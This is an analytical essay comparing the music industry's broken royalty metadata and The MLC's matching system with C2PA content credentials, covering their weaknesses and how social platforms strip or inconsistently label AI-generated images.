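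But someone still has to enter the right information. If Tom leaves the songwriter field blank for "Tin Weather", a blockchain will preserve the blank. Owners also may not want everyone to read their information. *Towards an Open and Scalable Music Metadata Layer* (2019), which describes a ledger-based design from MIT and the Berklee College of Music, accepts that rights data is often confidential and should then stay private. In *neume a public retro*, Fowler concludes after years of building such databases that a global one will probably never exist: "We lack incentives and business rationale."

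The largest public collection of rights-linked music metadata came from a 2025 leak of Spotify's catalogue through Anna's Archive, a site that distributes copied material, and not from any of the three families. Bodó calls the leak a turning point and is open to using the data, but acknowledges that this raises legal questions.

Two companion articles look at the institutions behind these failures. In *Music Metadata Minefield* (2026), Etienne Valk attributes the collapse of the central databases partly to misaligned payment systems and economic priorities. He had argued earlier on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that the most influential holders of metadata lack incentives to share it because it gives them an advantage over competitors. In *From repository to data space* (2026), Thomas Margoni and Leona King treat unmatched royalties as a problem of governance and institutional design more than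 of technology. They examine whether the current holders could keep the data under common rules for access and exchange, modeled on the EU's planned system for health records.

Their view of the cause does not settle what to build. In the same group of articles, collected by the University of Amsterdam's information-law institute (IViR), Martin Senftleben argues for one central, open EU repository of the notices that music companies already send to platforms and AI developers under EU copyright law. His plan differs from Margoni and King's on where to keep the data, but both rely on legal rules.

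All these articles came out of one EU-funded project, so their agreement about incentives counts for less than agreement between separate groups would. But people who build the systems give a similar account. MTUK's *Fixing Music's Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a discussion among music-technology companies, whose participants said that a different body controls each identifier and sets its own access rules. Even the standard format for registering songs reportedly has at least 27 society-specific variants.

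### Would better matching software have been enough?

Perhaps the industry lacked good enough software rather than the right incentives. Records don't have to agree perfectly if a program can recognise that they describe the same song. At the MTUK discussion, one participant said that machine learning now takes milliseconds to do a task that once took a team of analysts a long time. Most participants saw real potential for AI in matching and registration.

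The strongest evidence for this view comes from the 2007 to 2020 royalties that streaming services had failed to match before handing them over. By early 2026, The MLC had matched over $317 million of the $397 million, or nearly 80 percent, without every label and publisher first cleaning up its records.

But The MLC also had tens of millions of song registrations from the owners themselves, which the services had lacked, so these figures can't separate the effect of better software from the effect of better data. They do show that matching software stops helping once royalties are matched. When The MLC had matched $317 million of the old money, it had paid out only about $229 million. The remaining $88 million or so was held up mostly because owners had not claimed their shares or were disputing them. That was more than the roughly $80 million that remained unmatched.

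The first-attempt match rate has also barely changed since 2024, even though AI has improved enormously. This is only weak evidence against the software explanation, because the number of badly documented recordings arriving may also have risen. Participants in the MTUK discussion said that some companies already use AI to trace ownership with data collected from YouTube and Spotify, which are not verified copyright databases, and so risk producing wrong answers in bulk. AFEM's *Music Tech Companies Say Metadata, Rights Infrastructure and AI Frameworks Are Slowing* (2026), based on a survey of 22 companies, also favors consistent use of existing standards over better software. Better software would probably have recovered a good deal of money sooner, but only for songs that somebody had registered.

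### What the Music Modernization Act changed

Before 2021, American services licensed mechanical rights song by song. If the Copyright Office's records did not identify a song's owner, a service could file a notice with the Office and owed no royalties until the records did. A service that got the licensing wrong could face large infringement damages. The services complained to the Office that without an authoritative source of ownership data, even a well-intentioned company faced this risk.

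In 2018, Congress replaced this arrangement with the Music Modernization Act. The act provided for one body, The MLC, to issue a blanket licence and keep a public database of songs and owners. Senftleben and colleagues put The MLC's start-up budget at $33.5 million, about the same as the GRD's, and its expected spending between 2021 and 2028 at $227 million. A good part of the difference between the two projects is that Congress settled who would pay. Streaming services pay for The MLC, whereas collecting societies were to have paid for most of the GRD.

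The Act's protection from certain infringement claims gave the services a reason to hand over their old unmatched royalties and the usage data behind them. The data mattered as much as the money, because The MLC could hardly have found the owners of $424 million without knowing which recordings had earned it. The Act offered each service its own benefit, whereas the GRD had asked its members to share valuable records for a benefit spread across the whole industry.

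Owners could then search the results. In 2015 the Copyright Office had found no comprehensive public database that linked ISRCs to ISWCs. The MLC's members can now search unmatched recordings and suggest which of their songs each one contains. They can also claim missing shares of songs that someone else registered. This gives the work to the people who lose money when it isn't done. Ruth, for instance, could search for "Tin Weather" and find the recordings that Tom's new codes had left unmatched.

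Finally, The MLC keeps reprocessing old royalties against newly registered songs. Registrations keep arriving as membership grows. The MLC's *Looking Ahead* (2026) reports more than 85,000 members in June, up from nearly 77,000 at the start of the year. If the match rate for 2021 streams started near the 84 or 85 percent typical of first attempts in 2024 and 2025, reprocessing has raised it by about ten percentage points, to today's 94 percent.

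The gains from matching are getting smaller. Over 95 percent of the recordings still unmatched have earned less than a dollar each, and these have earned five or six cents on average, so paying a researcher to identify one would cost more than the recording has earned.

All four changes came together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The order of events suggests the legal changes mattered most. Registrations, search tools and repeated matching could not have helped much while about twenty separate companies still held the money and the usage data.

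### Who gets what is left?

The Act requires the MLC to hold the remaining royalties and keep looking for their owners for at least three years. After that, it must eventually distribute what is left by market share, so the money goes to owners of songs that are already earning.

The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* sets out the plan. Payments start in April 2027 with what remains from January 2021, and each later month's payment will deal with one more month of old royalties. The MLC will do a separate calculation for every service and every subscription offering:

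extra payment to a song = money left over × (what the song earned ÷ what all songs earned)

Suppose a subscription plan paid out $1,000,000 in royalties for January 2021, and $50,000 more still has no known owner. A song that earned $200 from that plan would receive another $10, plus interest. A song that The MLC never matched would receive nothing, even though its royalties are part of the $50,000.

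The first payment will be fairly small. When The MLC described its plans in early 2026, less than $7 million remained from January 2021, and it expected that amount to shrink further before the payment. The $424 million in Hypebot's article belongs to the separate historical pool, which The MLC will turn to only after it has the monthly payments working. It has not announced a date for that.

Market-share payments weaken the largest owners' reasons to repair the records. For example, a publisher whose songs earn 25 percent of a service's royalties receives $100 if it finds $100 of its own unmatched money. If it does nothing, it eventually gets about $25 of that money through the market-share payment, so it gains only about $75 from the repair. A songwriter with a negligible market share gains nearly the full $100 from the same repair. The large publisher also loses the $25 it would have received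 when somebody else finds $100 that belongs to another owner.

Under this arrangement, a large publisher still has good reason to fix its own records but less reason to help fix anyone else's. This matters because so many missing links need information from two parties. Jim Griffin, a music-data specialist, had complained about a similar practice before the Act passed. The Copyright Office quotes his testimony that organisations put the unidentified money they collected into "pools of unattributed income, divided through market share formulas".

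The MLC replies that further matching brings diminishing returns and that Congress did not intend it to keep the money indefinitely. It also points out that it will have had six years to find the owners of royalties from 2021, twice the legal minimum. This is a fair answer to the objection that The MLC is giving up too soon, but it doesn't address the incentive. A better defence might be that the alternatives have problems too. Returning the money to the services would reward them for poor matching, and holding it forever would pay nobody. The long wait also weakens the incentive, because a publisher that neglected the records today would wait years for its share of a sum it could not predict.

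### Britain's attempt to fix the data before release

The American system repairs records after people have played the music, whereas Britain has tried to get the data right beforehand, by agreement. In the UK government's *United Kingdom Industry Agreement on Music Streaming Metadata* (2023), industry bodies promised to work for two years towards a core set of data that would accompany every new recording, including identifiers for the song and its writers "where available".

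Under a code of practice, managers and publishers should get writers to agree their shares as early as possible. Labels and distributors should pass on whatever song data they receive, and streaming services should accept it and include it in their reports. The Intellectual Property Office supervises, but its role is to monitor progress, report to ministers and try to broker solutions.

The agreement left open the hardest question, which was who was the authoritative source for the link between a recording and its song. It acknowledged that the industry had not settled this and asked a group of experts to explore it. One possible result was a definitive registry of links between ISRCs and ISWCs, which the GRD had also left out.

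The two years ended in 2025. According to streaming services' figures in Collopy's 2026 study, fewer than 0.1 percent of recordings still arrived mapped to an ISWC. These figures are limited evidence about the agreement's effect, because some may date from its early months and there is no earlier measurement to compare them with. Still, it is hard to see how the percentage could be so low if the agreement had succeeded on this point.

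A government that wanted to go further would be constrained by the Berne Convention, the main international copyright agreement. Senftleben and colleagues note that it forbids countries to make copyright depend on formalities such as registration. The American approach avoids most of this difficulty because an unregistered song keeps its copyright and only the payment is delayed.

### A late royalty and a late warning

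A royalty paid years late, with interest, is still worth having, but a warning about a deceptive image soon loses most of its value. Suppose someone circulates a fabricated photograph of a candidate two days before an election, and a researcher recovers the record of its origin three months later. The discovery comes too late to help people who voted in that election, but it may help a court or a historian, and it can protect people who see the picture when it resurfaces, as old fakes often do.

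A single responsible body, compulsory data sharing and public search could all be useful for AI-generated content. Repeated matching has helped songwriters a great deal, but it would be useful mainly for pictures that are still circulating when the match is made. Warning the first viewers requires a record that arrives with the picture, and the music industry has made the least progress on providing records that early.

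## How do content credentials work, and which of music's faults do they remove?

A content credential is a record written by the camera or program that makes a picture. It is usually stored in the picture's file, so a viewer's software can read it without searching a database. C2PA, whose technical term for a credential is "manifest", published version 2.3 of its standard in January 2026 and version 2.4 in April.

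### The parts of a manifest

A manifest consists mostly of assertions, which are statements about the file. One might give the time a camera took a photograph, and another might record that an AI system generated an image. The program also writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data, and changing the data even slightly produces a different hash.

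Next the program signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should be able to use. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. That key comes in a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for who owns the key. Because the claim contains a hash of every assertion, this single signature protects all of them.

One assertion, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the picture, which ties the manifest to the exact data of one file. If someone copies the manifest into a different picture, the hashes won't match. The hash has to skip the part of the file where the manifest will sit, and the standard lets a program skip other parts too.

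A checker (any software that verifies credentials) also needs a trust list, kept outside the file, of the certificate authorities that C2PA accepts. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases every trust decision on the signer's identity. The signing program can also obtain a time-stamp from an independent service to confirm when it signed. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe founded to promote the standard, the time-stamp lets a checker confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, even if it has since expired.

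### One picture, from a generator to a newspaper

Suppose Tom wants a cover for "Tin Weather" and asks an image generator for a tin-roofed house in a storm. The generator writes an assertion that an AI system created the picture, adds a hash of the image, lists both in a claim and signs the claim with the generator company's key, so Tom types nothing except his prompt.

Tom then opens the picture in an editing program that supports credentials, crops it and darkens the sky. These edits change the image, so the old hash no longer matches. Export is one of the points at which C2PA recommends creating a manifest. When Tom exports the picture, the program writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of his edits. It keeps the first manifest and records the original picture as an "ingredient" of the edited one.

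The editing program also has to check the original image before using it. The finished file doesn't contain that image, so nobody can repeat the check later, as C2PA explains in its guide to the standard. The program therefore stores the result of its check, and later viewers have to trust that result.

A month later, somebody sends the file to a local newspaper as a photograph of storm damage. The picture editor opens it in a checker, which finds the newest manifest, recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate authority on the trust list. The checker then displays the history from both manifests, and she learns that the image came from an AI generator.

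All this depends on the file still having its manifest, which many websites remove, and on the software Tom used. If he had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support credentials, the hash would have stopped matching. He could then have opened the picture in a program that does support them and exported it with a new, valid manifest. Under C2PA's guide, whoever signs that manifest implicitly vouches for the earlier crop, even though the signing program has no record of it.

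### What a checker can report

A check can end in four ways:

- The credential is valid and comes from a listed signer. The hashes and signature match, and an authority on the trust list issued the certificate.
- Someone has altered the file or the credential, because a hash or the signature no longer matches.
- The credential is intact but comes from an unknown signer. A small newspaper that made its own certificate would get this result, and so would a forger who did the same.
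- The file has no credential.

An "altered" result doesn't show who made the change or why. Resizing a picture for a website can break the hash, just as replacing a face can. A missing credential is even less informative, because credentials are voluntary and anyone can remove them. C2PA's guide gives "Maybe" as the answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials.

### True signatures on false statements

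A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the statements about a file, and that nobody has since changed those statements or the file's protected parts. The statements may still be wrong. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes this distinction, and C2PA's guide also states that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

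A signed statement can be false without anyone being dishonest. A camera whose clock is a year slow may sign the wrong date, and the signature will still be valid. A picture can also mislead when every statement attached to it is true. For example, a camera aimed at a computer screen can correctly record that it took a photograph, while viewers assume it was at the scene shown on the screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this by testing whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat display, but the test can't detect whether the people in front of the lens were acting.

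### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera in late August 2025, and a photographer known as Horshack soon found a way to misuse them. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several raw images and sign the result even if one of them came from a camera without credentials. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack then wrote software that disguises an ordinary image file as a Nikon raw file. He used it to get the camera to sign an AI-generated picture.

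The camera signed a picture it had not taken because it failed to check where the picture came from. He had not stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke all the certificates. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that a camera could go on signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service. Checkers also went on accepting the pictures. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that C2PA's software could look up revoked certificates but didn't do so by default.

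*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation of the certificate on Horshack's camera to November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the signature on his AI picture as valid. Another checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither checker showed that the certificate had been revoked.

Heise expected a permanent repair to need new firmware. Nikon updated the Z6 III's firmware in October 2026. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes to exposure, lenses and menus but none to credentials. Nikon has apparently not restarted the service more than a year after the suspension.

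### What the security analysis found

The Nikon picture was one example in a much broader study. Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of checkers, and version 0.1 of C2PA's product certification programme. They also built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that helps researchers find cases where the signer and the checker disagree.

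The researchers judged C2PA against five goals and concluded that it met none of them. Two of the goals are C2PA's own. A checker should detect changes to the credential and to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three more that they considered essential. The signer and the checker should agree on the time of signing, different checkers should agree with each other, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable.

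Several of the weaknesses are in the standard itself. It permits only one way to check whether a certificate has been revoked, which is to ask an online service about that particular certificate. Because the query can reveal what someone is looking at, the standard makes the check optional. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer checkers to download whole lists of revoked certificates, which reveals less, but the standard forbids this.

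The researchers could also swap one time-stamp for another without detection, because a time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. An honest time-stamping service confirms only the current time, so a swap would presumably make an old picture look newer. That could still help somebody pass off a picture of an old disaster as today's.

A third weakness is that the hash skips some parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left the GPS location of its photographs out of the hash. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a certified checker displayed the false location without detecting the change.

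Other weaknesses are in the products. Some checkers kept accepting certificates known to be compromised, and different checkers gave contradictory results for the same file, sometimes about whether AI had generated it. The standard contributes to these contradictions by leaving out information, such as version numbers, that checkers would need to produce the same result.

Some credentials also stopped working with age. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates explain part of this problem. Music's records, by contrast, tend to improve with age.

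The individual findings are less serious than "none of the five" suggests. C2PA never promised to protect the whole file, so the altered GPS location violates the researchers' goal, not one of C2PA's. C2PA's own two goals fail mainly because of revocation, which an attacker can exploit only with a compromised key or a device as flawed as the Z6 III. None of the study's six main findings describes a way to alter the protected part of a soundly signed picture without detection. But viewers seldom know which parts are protected, and the Nikon case shows that such flawed devices exist.

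The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right where one false picture could do great damage. Their advice is a weaker reason to ignore credentials as routine labels on AI-generated pictures whose makers have no reason to deceive anyone.

A stricter revocation rule that rejected every picture signed with a revoked Nikon certificate would catch Horshack's, but it would also discredit genuine photographs from the same cameras. Time-stamps can't separate fakes from genuine photographs, because a camera can sign a fake while its certificate is still valid.

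C2PA has apparently not published a direct reply, and its news page carried none by the end of July 2026. But Google's phone and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the changes the researchers suggested, and C2PA announced that version 2.3 updated data validation and tamper detection. The researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Certified products and adoption

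Products that pass C2PA's conformance programme can use certificates from its official trust list. Earlier products used an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Certificates on the old list still work until they expire, and C2PA promises that files signed before then will remain valid under the older rules. A checker that uses only the new list could therefore report a validly signed older file as coming from an unknown signer.

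Two certified checkers reached opposite verdicts on the Nikon picture, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the programme "ensures that implementations of the standard behave consistently and predictably". Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA certified products largely on their makers' own reports, without examining how the products worked. They studied an early version of the programme, and C2PA may have tightened it since.

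Companies are still adopting credentials quickly. C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. In May, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, initially for two camera models. On 2 December, Sony launched a service that lets photographers share the results of an authenticity check as a web report (Pageau, 2026).

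These announcements give the number of organisations and products, but not the share of pictures that reach viewers with a readable credential, which a comparison with music needs. Recording codes were nearly universal in music, but they alone did not get songwriters paid.

### Music's faults, one by one

| Fault in music's records | Do content credentials remove it? |
|---|---|
| People mistype details or leave them out | Mostly, where software can record the fact itself |
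| Registration comes after release | Yes, if the software signs when it creates the file |
| The link is in another company's database | Mostly, because the record is in the file |
| Somebody changes the details in transit | No, but a checker can detect changes to protected data |
| The record gets lost in transit | No |
| The original statement is wrong | No |
| Different parties' records disagree | No |

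The largest gain comes from creating the record automatically and early. Tom skipped the songwriter field for "Tin Weather", but labelling his cover picture took him no effort, and the label existed before he could send the picture to anyone. Checkers also need far less from a registry, because a C2PA checker only has to find a certificate authority on a list, while the MLC has to find one song among tens of millions.

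Credentials do this well partly because they record facts that are easier to establish than those in music's databases. An image generator can reliably record that it generated a picture. No distributor's software could have recorded how Ruth and Tom divided their song, because that depended on an agreement between two people. A credential meant to record who owns a picture would have the same problem.

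The revoked Nikon certificates show that separate records can still disagree in a system built around signatures. One organisation's records showed that the certificates were no longer valid, but checkers run by others did not consult those records. The records of "Tin Weather" failed in much the same way.

Two signers can also disagree. If a photographer and a picture agency sign conflicting accounts of who made a photograph, a checker can confirm that neither account has been altered, but it can't determine which is correct.

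### Why the core standard leaves out the creator's name

The signature on a credential normally belongs to the company whose camera or software created it, so Tom's cover picture carries two companies' signatures but not Tom's. Version 1.0 of the standard let C2PA manifests include digital identity credentials for the individuals involved, but by August 2024, slides from C2PA (2024) listed identity as an extension outside the core standard.

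A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, writes that extension. Its *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and describe their role in making the file. They choose which assertions to vouch for and sign a list of those assertions' hashes with a separate key. Ruth could sign the statement that she edited a picture without vouching for where the original came from.

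C2PA says it left identity out of its core specification to protect privacy. In one of its examples, a human rights worker films police violence and sends the footage to an organisation, which removes details about the worker before using the footage as evidence. A standard that required a name would put the worker at risk from the moment of filming.

Making identity optional reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. People who use the extension put their names in the manifest that travels with the file, and an employer or platform could require them to use it. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) lists outside databases, digital wallets and identity systems among the things that credentials can connect to, so a name may spread well beyond the file.

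C2PA leaves names out, so it also avoids the kind of delay that held up the ISWC for "Tin Weather". A camera can sign a photograph immediately because it doesn't have to establish who is holding it. But a credential can then be complete and valid without showing who made the picture.

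## What happens to content credentials on social platforms?

Social networks usually show people the platform's own copy of a picture instead of the uploaded file, and most of these copies lack the content credential.

Suppose Tom posts his cover for "Tin Weather" from his phone. The app may shrink or convert the picture to save data before sending it. The platform's servers then decode the file into pixels and resize the picture into several versions (perhaps a thumbnail, one for phones and one for large screens). They compress each version and save it as a new file, leaving out most or all of the metadata. A viewer's app downloads whichever version suits the screen. Videos go through much the same process.

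Platforms have decent reasons to drop metadata. A photograph's metadata can include the GPS coordinates of someone's home, and a few extra kilobytes per picture add up over billions of downloads. But software that keeps only the pixels also deletes the credential. C2PA acknowledges that its standard does not protect against the complete removal of a manifest. OpenAI adds a hidden watermark to its images partly for this reason, and describes it as a signal for cases where the metadata does not survive.

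To preserve the history, the platform has to check Tom's old manifest and sign a new one, as his editing program did. It can't just copy the old manifest into the new file, because compression changes the data and the hash no longer matches. A platform has to build this step deliberately, and without it, credentials can be lost even if nobody decided to remove them.

### Keeping a credential, reading it or ignoring it

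A platform that receives Tom's picture can do one of three things with its credential:

- Keep it, by signing a new manifest as described above. Anyone who downloads the picture can then inspect its history.
- Read it, show a label such as "AI-generated", and discard it. Viewers on the platform learn the main fact, but anyone who saves the picture and sends it to a newspaper sends a file with no history.
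- Ignore it, so that nobody learns anything from it.

A company can claim to support content credentials even if it only reads them, so viewers can't learn much from the claim alone. If a platform reads the data but doesn't display it, viewers see the same thing they would if the platform ignored it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that some platforms do this and use the data only internally.

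In *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post tested whether platforms label AI-generated video and preserve its credentials. The newspaper made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried a credential issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube warned that the video was fake, and viewers had to open the description to see the warning, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

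One clip is weak evidence of how often a platform adds labels. It is stronger evidence that platforms discard credentials, because they process most uploads in a standard way and all eight gave the same result. The test was slightly unfair to Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to label AI images but not AI video, as TikTok and LinkedIn had.

TikTok had also said in 2024 that credentials would stay on content after people downloaded it, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*. That promise seems to have covered only AI content made on TikTok, so losing the credential on a clip made elsewhere did not necessarily break it.

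Viewers can't easily make up for the loss with their own tools. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) describes two weeks of using a browser extension that displays credentials on web pages. PetaPixel found it mostly useless and blamed the patchy adoption of credentials rather than the extension. A suspicious viewer could instead try a detector from the company whose AI might have made the picture. In August 2026, Indicator found that only six of thirteen companies had such detectors, and it fooled all but one of the detectors.

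### Indicator's two audits

The most useful figures on labelling come from two audits that Indicator published five months apart. For the first, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025), Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

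Mantzarlis repeated the exercise in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026. He made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them to the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved since October and Google was adding C2PA metadata to its output more consistently.

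The two audits used different mixes of files, which may account for part of the change in the rates. TikTok's improvement looks real, though, because in October it labelled no AI videos made with outside tools, and in March it labelled about a third of a set made entirely with them.

These were fairly easy tests. The generators came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, the platforms had promised to label it, and Mantzarlis was not trying to evade detection. In 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, looked instead at AI images already appearing in search results. It found labels on only about half of the TikTok posts and 23 percent of the 13 Instagram posts. Creators can label their own posts, so these rates don't show how often the platforms' software worked.

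Company totals are harder to interpret. When TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total includes labels based on credentials, labels based on watermarks and labels added by creators. The announcement doesn't give the total amount of AI content on TikTok, so the labelled content could be nearly all of it or a small part.

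Written policies don't determine what happens to credentials either. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms whose policies describe detecting AI content from watermarks or credentials added when it was made. The nine include Instagram and the other four platforms that Indicator audited.

### The same term in two places

Much of the variation in the March results comes from where each company puts its mark. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains Digital Source Type, a standard vocabulary for describing how a picture was made, which includes a term for AI generation. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use this vocabulary, but Meta writes the term in an ordinary IPTC metadata field, while Google and OpenAI write it inside a C2PA manifest.

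IPTC worked out from Indicator's results which metadata each platform was reading. LinkedIn appeared to read C2PA manifests but not the IPTC field, and Instagram appeared to do the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it could handle only OpenAI's fairly simple manifests. It missed Google's files, which used a different version of the C2PA standard and more complex assertions.

| Platform | OpenAI's files | Google's files | Meta's files | Share labelled |
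|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Missed | 67% |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Missed | Labelled | 67% |
| Instagram | Apparently missed | Apparently missed | Some labelled | 14% |

The pattern explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied. If LinkedIn missed only Meta's files and Pinterest missed only Google's, Meta and Google must each have supplied a third of the files, and OpenAI the rest. If Instagram received the same mix, about 35 of its 105 images came from Meta AI. Instagram labelled only 15 images in all, so it labelled fewer than half of the images from its parent company's generator.

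Music's ISRCs and ISWCs often go unlinked too, but linking them requires a fact that may be in neither record. The IPTC field and the C2PA manifest can hold the same fact in the same words, so LinkedIn would only need to check both, without asking Meta who made a picture or searching a registry.

IPTC recommends that AI companies write the term in both places, which would help even on platforms that never change their software. IPTC has an interest in promoting its own field, but the advice is sensible and probably easy to follow. However, the ordinary field has no signature, so anyone with a metadata editor can add the term to a genuine photograph or delete it from a fake.

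### Why the losses come in blocks

Five things have to go right before a viewer sees a label. The generator has to write the record, the record has to reach the platform intact, the platform has to look in the right place, its software has to understand what it finds, and the app has to display the result. If each step worked for 90 percent of files, independently of the others, about 59 percent of files would get a label:

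0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

That is close to some of Indicator's rates, but the model is wrong about how the losses happen. It gives each file a 41 percent chance of missing its label on any one platform. If platforms also failed independently, a file posted to LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube would miss its label on all three only about 7 percent of the time (0.41³ ≈ 0.07). But IPTC found that none of the three recognised Meta AI's images. The same missing credential caused all three failures, so posting such an image to more platforms would not have helped.

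Indicator found that a file's chances of being labeled depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. The tool matters because a platform can't read a credential that was never attached. When TikTok (2024) adopted credentials, it warned that automatic labels might increase only gradually, since it could identify only files that arrived with credentials. The Washington Post noted that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible watermark. The device probably matters because some phones and apps convert files before sending them.

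Clustered failures are easier to repair than scattered ones. In the independent model, perfecting one of the five steps raises the result only from 59 to 66 percent. In Indicator's test, LinkedIn could have gone from 67 percent to nearly 100 by reading the IPTC field. Meta alone could have produced the same gain by adding credentials to its images.

Generators have since been marking more of their output. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, found C2PA metadata in sample files from Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway.

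The blocks also make it hard to apply an overall rate elsewhere. LinkedIn's 67 percent comes from a test in which Meta supplied a third of the files. If Meta AI made 80 percent of the AI pictures that people posted there, the same software would label at most 20 percent of them. One faulty update at a large generator could also remove the labels from millions of pictures.

### Naming a payee and answering yes or no

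Paying royalties requires a much more exact answer than labeling AI content, so royalties may seem a poor guide to labels. The MLC has to pick one song out of more than 50 million, which takes about 26 yes-or-no answers (2²⁶ is about 67 million), and then name everyone who owns a share of it. A platform only has to answer one yes-or-no question, whether to show an AI label.

Platforms have apparently done worse at labelling AI-generated files than The MLC has at matching royalties, although labelling should be much easier. This suggests that difficulty isn't the main problem. The MLC matches about 83 percent of royalties on its first attempt, while the best platforms in Indicator's second audit labelled 67 percent of files. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because The MLC weights recordings by the money they earn and Indicator counted every file equally. But the audits do show that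 platforms can fail to answer even a simple question. LinkedIn, for example, apparently never read the field that identified Meta's pictures as AI-generated.

The simpler question makes repairs much easier. One software change can cover every picture from a generator, if past formats allow it, whereas linking "Tin Weather" to its recordings doesn't help match the next song. The comparison with music is therefore more useful for predicting that labels will go missing than for predicting how long they will stay missing.

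Labels are also an incomplete guide to whether AI made a picture. An unlabelled picture might come from a camera, or from an AI tool whose mark the platform missed. Many pictures combine the two, such as a photograph edited with AI to remove a lamp post. Instagram exempts minor AI edits and obviously stylised material from its labelling rule. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is developing labels that explain how somebody used AI in a post and why X's software flagged it.

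Platforms can also label genuine work as AI-generated. A photographer whose real picture of a flood carries an AI label may lose credibility, and the label misleads viewers. Yet *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal AI labels on human-made work. Indicator tested only AI-generated files, so its rates measure missed labels but not false ones, and a platform that labelled every upload as AI would have scored 100 percent.

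### Is the obstacle ability or will?

*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, warns against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver, according to the one-line summary in Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*. The study by Golaszewski and colleagues supports this warning, since the flaws it identifies would remain even if platforms preserved every credential.

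People who promote the standards put more of the blame on the platforms. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that technology companies had the talent to implement C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Parsons was less critical. In October 2025 he acknowledged that platforms displayed credentials inconsistently, but expected more platforms to display them in the coming months.

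The two positions are compatible, though neither man was answering RAND. Quinn explained why platforms fail to show labels they could show. RAND's warning is about how much protection people should expect from provenance in general. A working label on every marked file would be an improvement, but it wouldn't stop a camera from signing a fake.

The audits mostly support Quinn on the narrower matter of showing labels. LinkedIn labelled all the test files from Google and OpenAI, so other large platforms could presumably do the same. Meta's case is hard to explain by a lack of expertise. It joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024 (Linux Foundation, *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*, 2024), but eighteen months later Indicator found that it still didn't seem to be adding credentials to images and videos from meta.ai.

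Lack of will explains only part of this, because companies can implement the same standard differently. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA, but Pinterest could read the credentials from only one of them. Somebody has to test each generator's files on each platform and keep testing as both change. That work is dull and no single company is responsible for all of it, which was roughly true of song data before The MLC. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, asked companies to name any technical obstacles publicly so that others could help. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator only that labelling was a work in progress.

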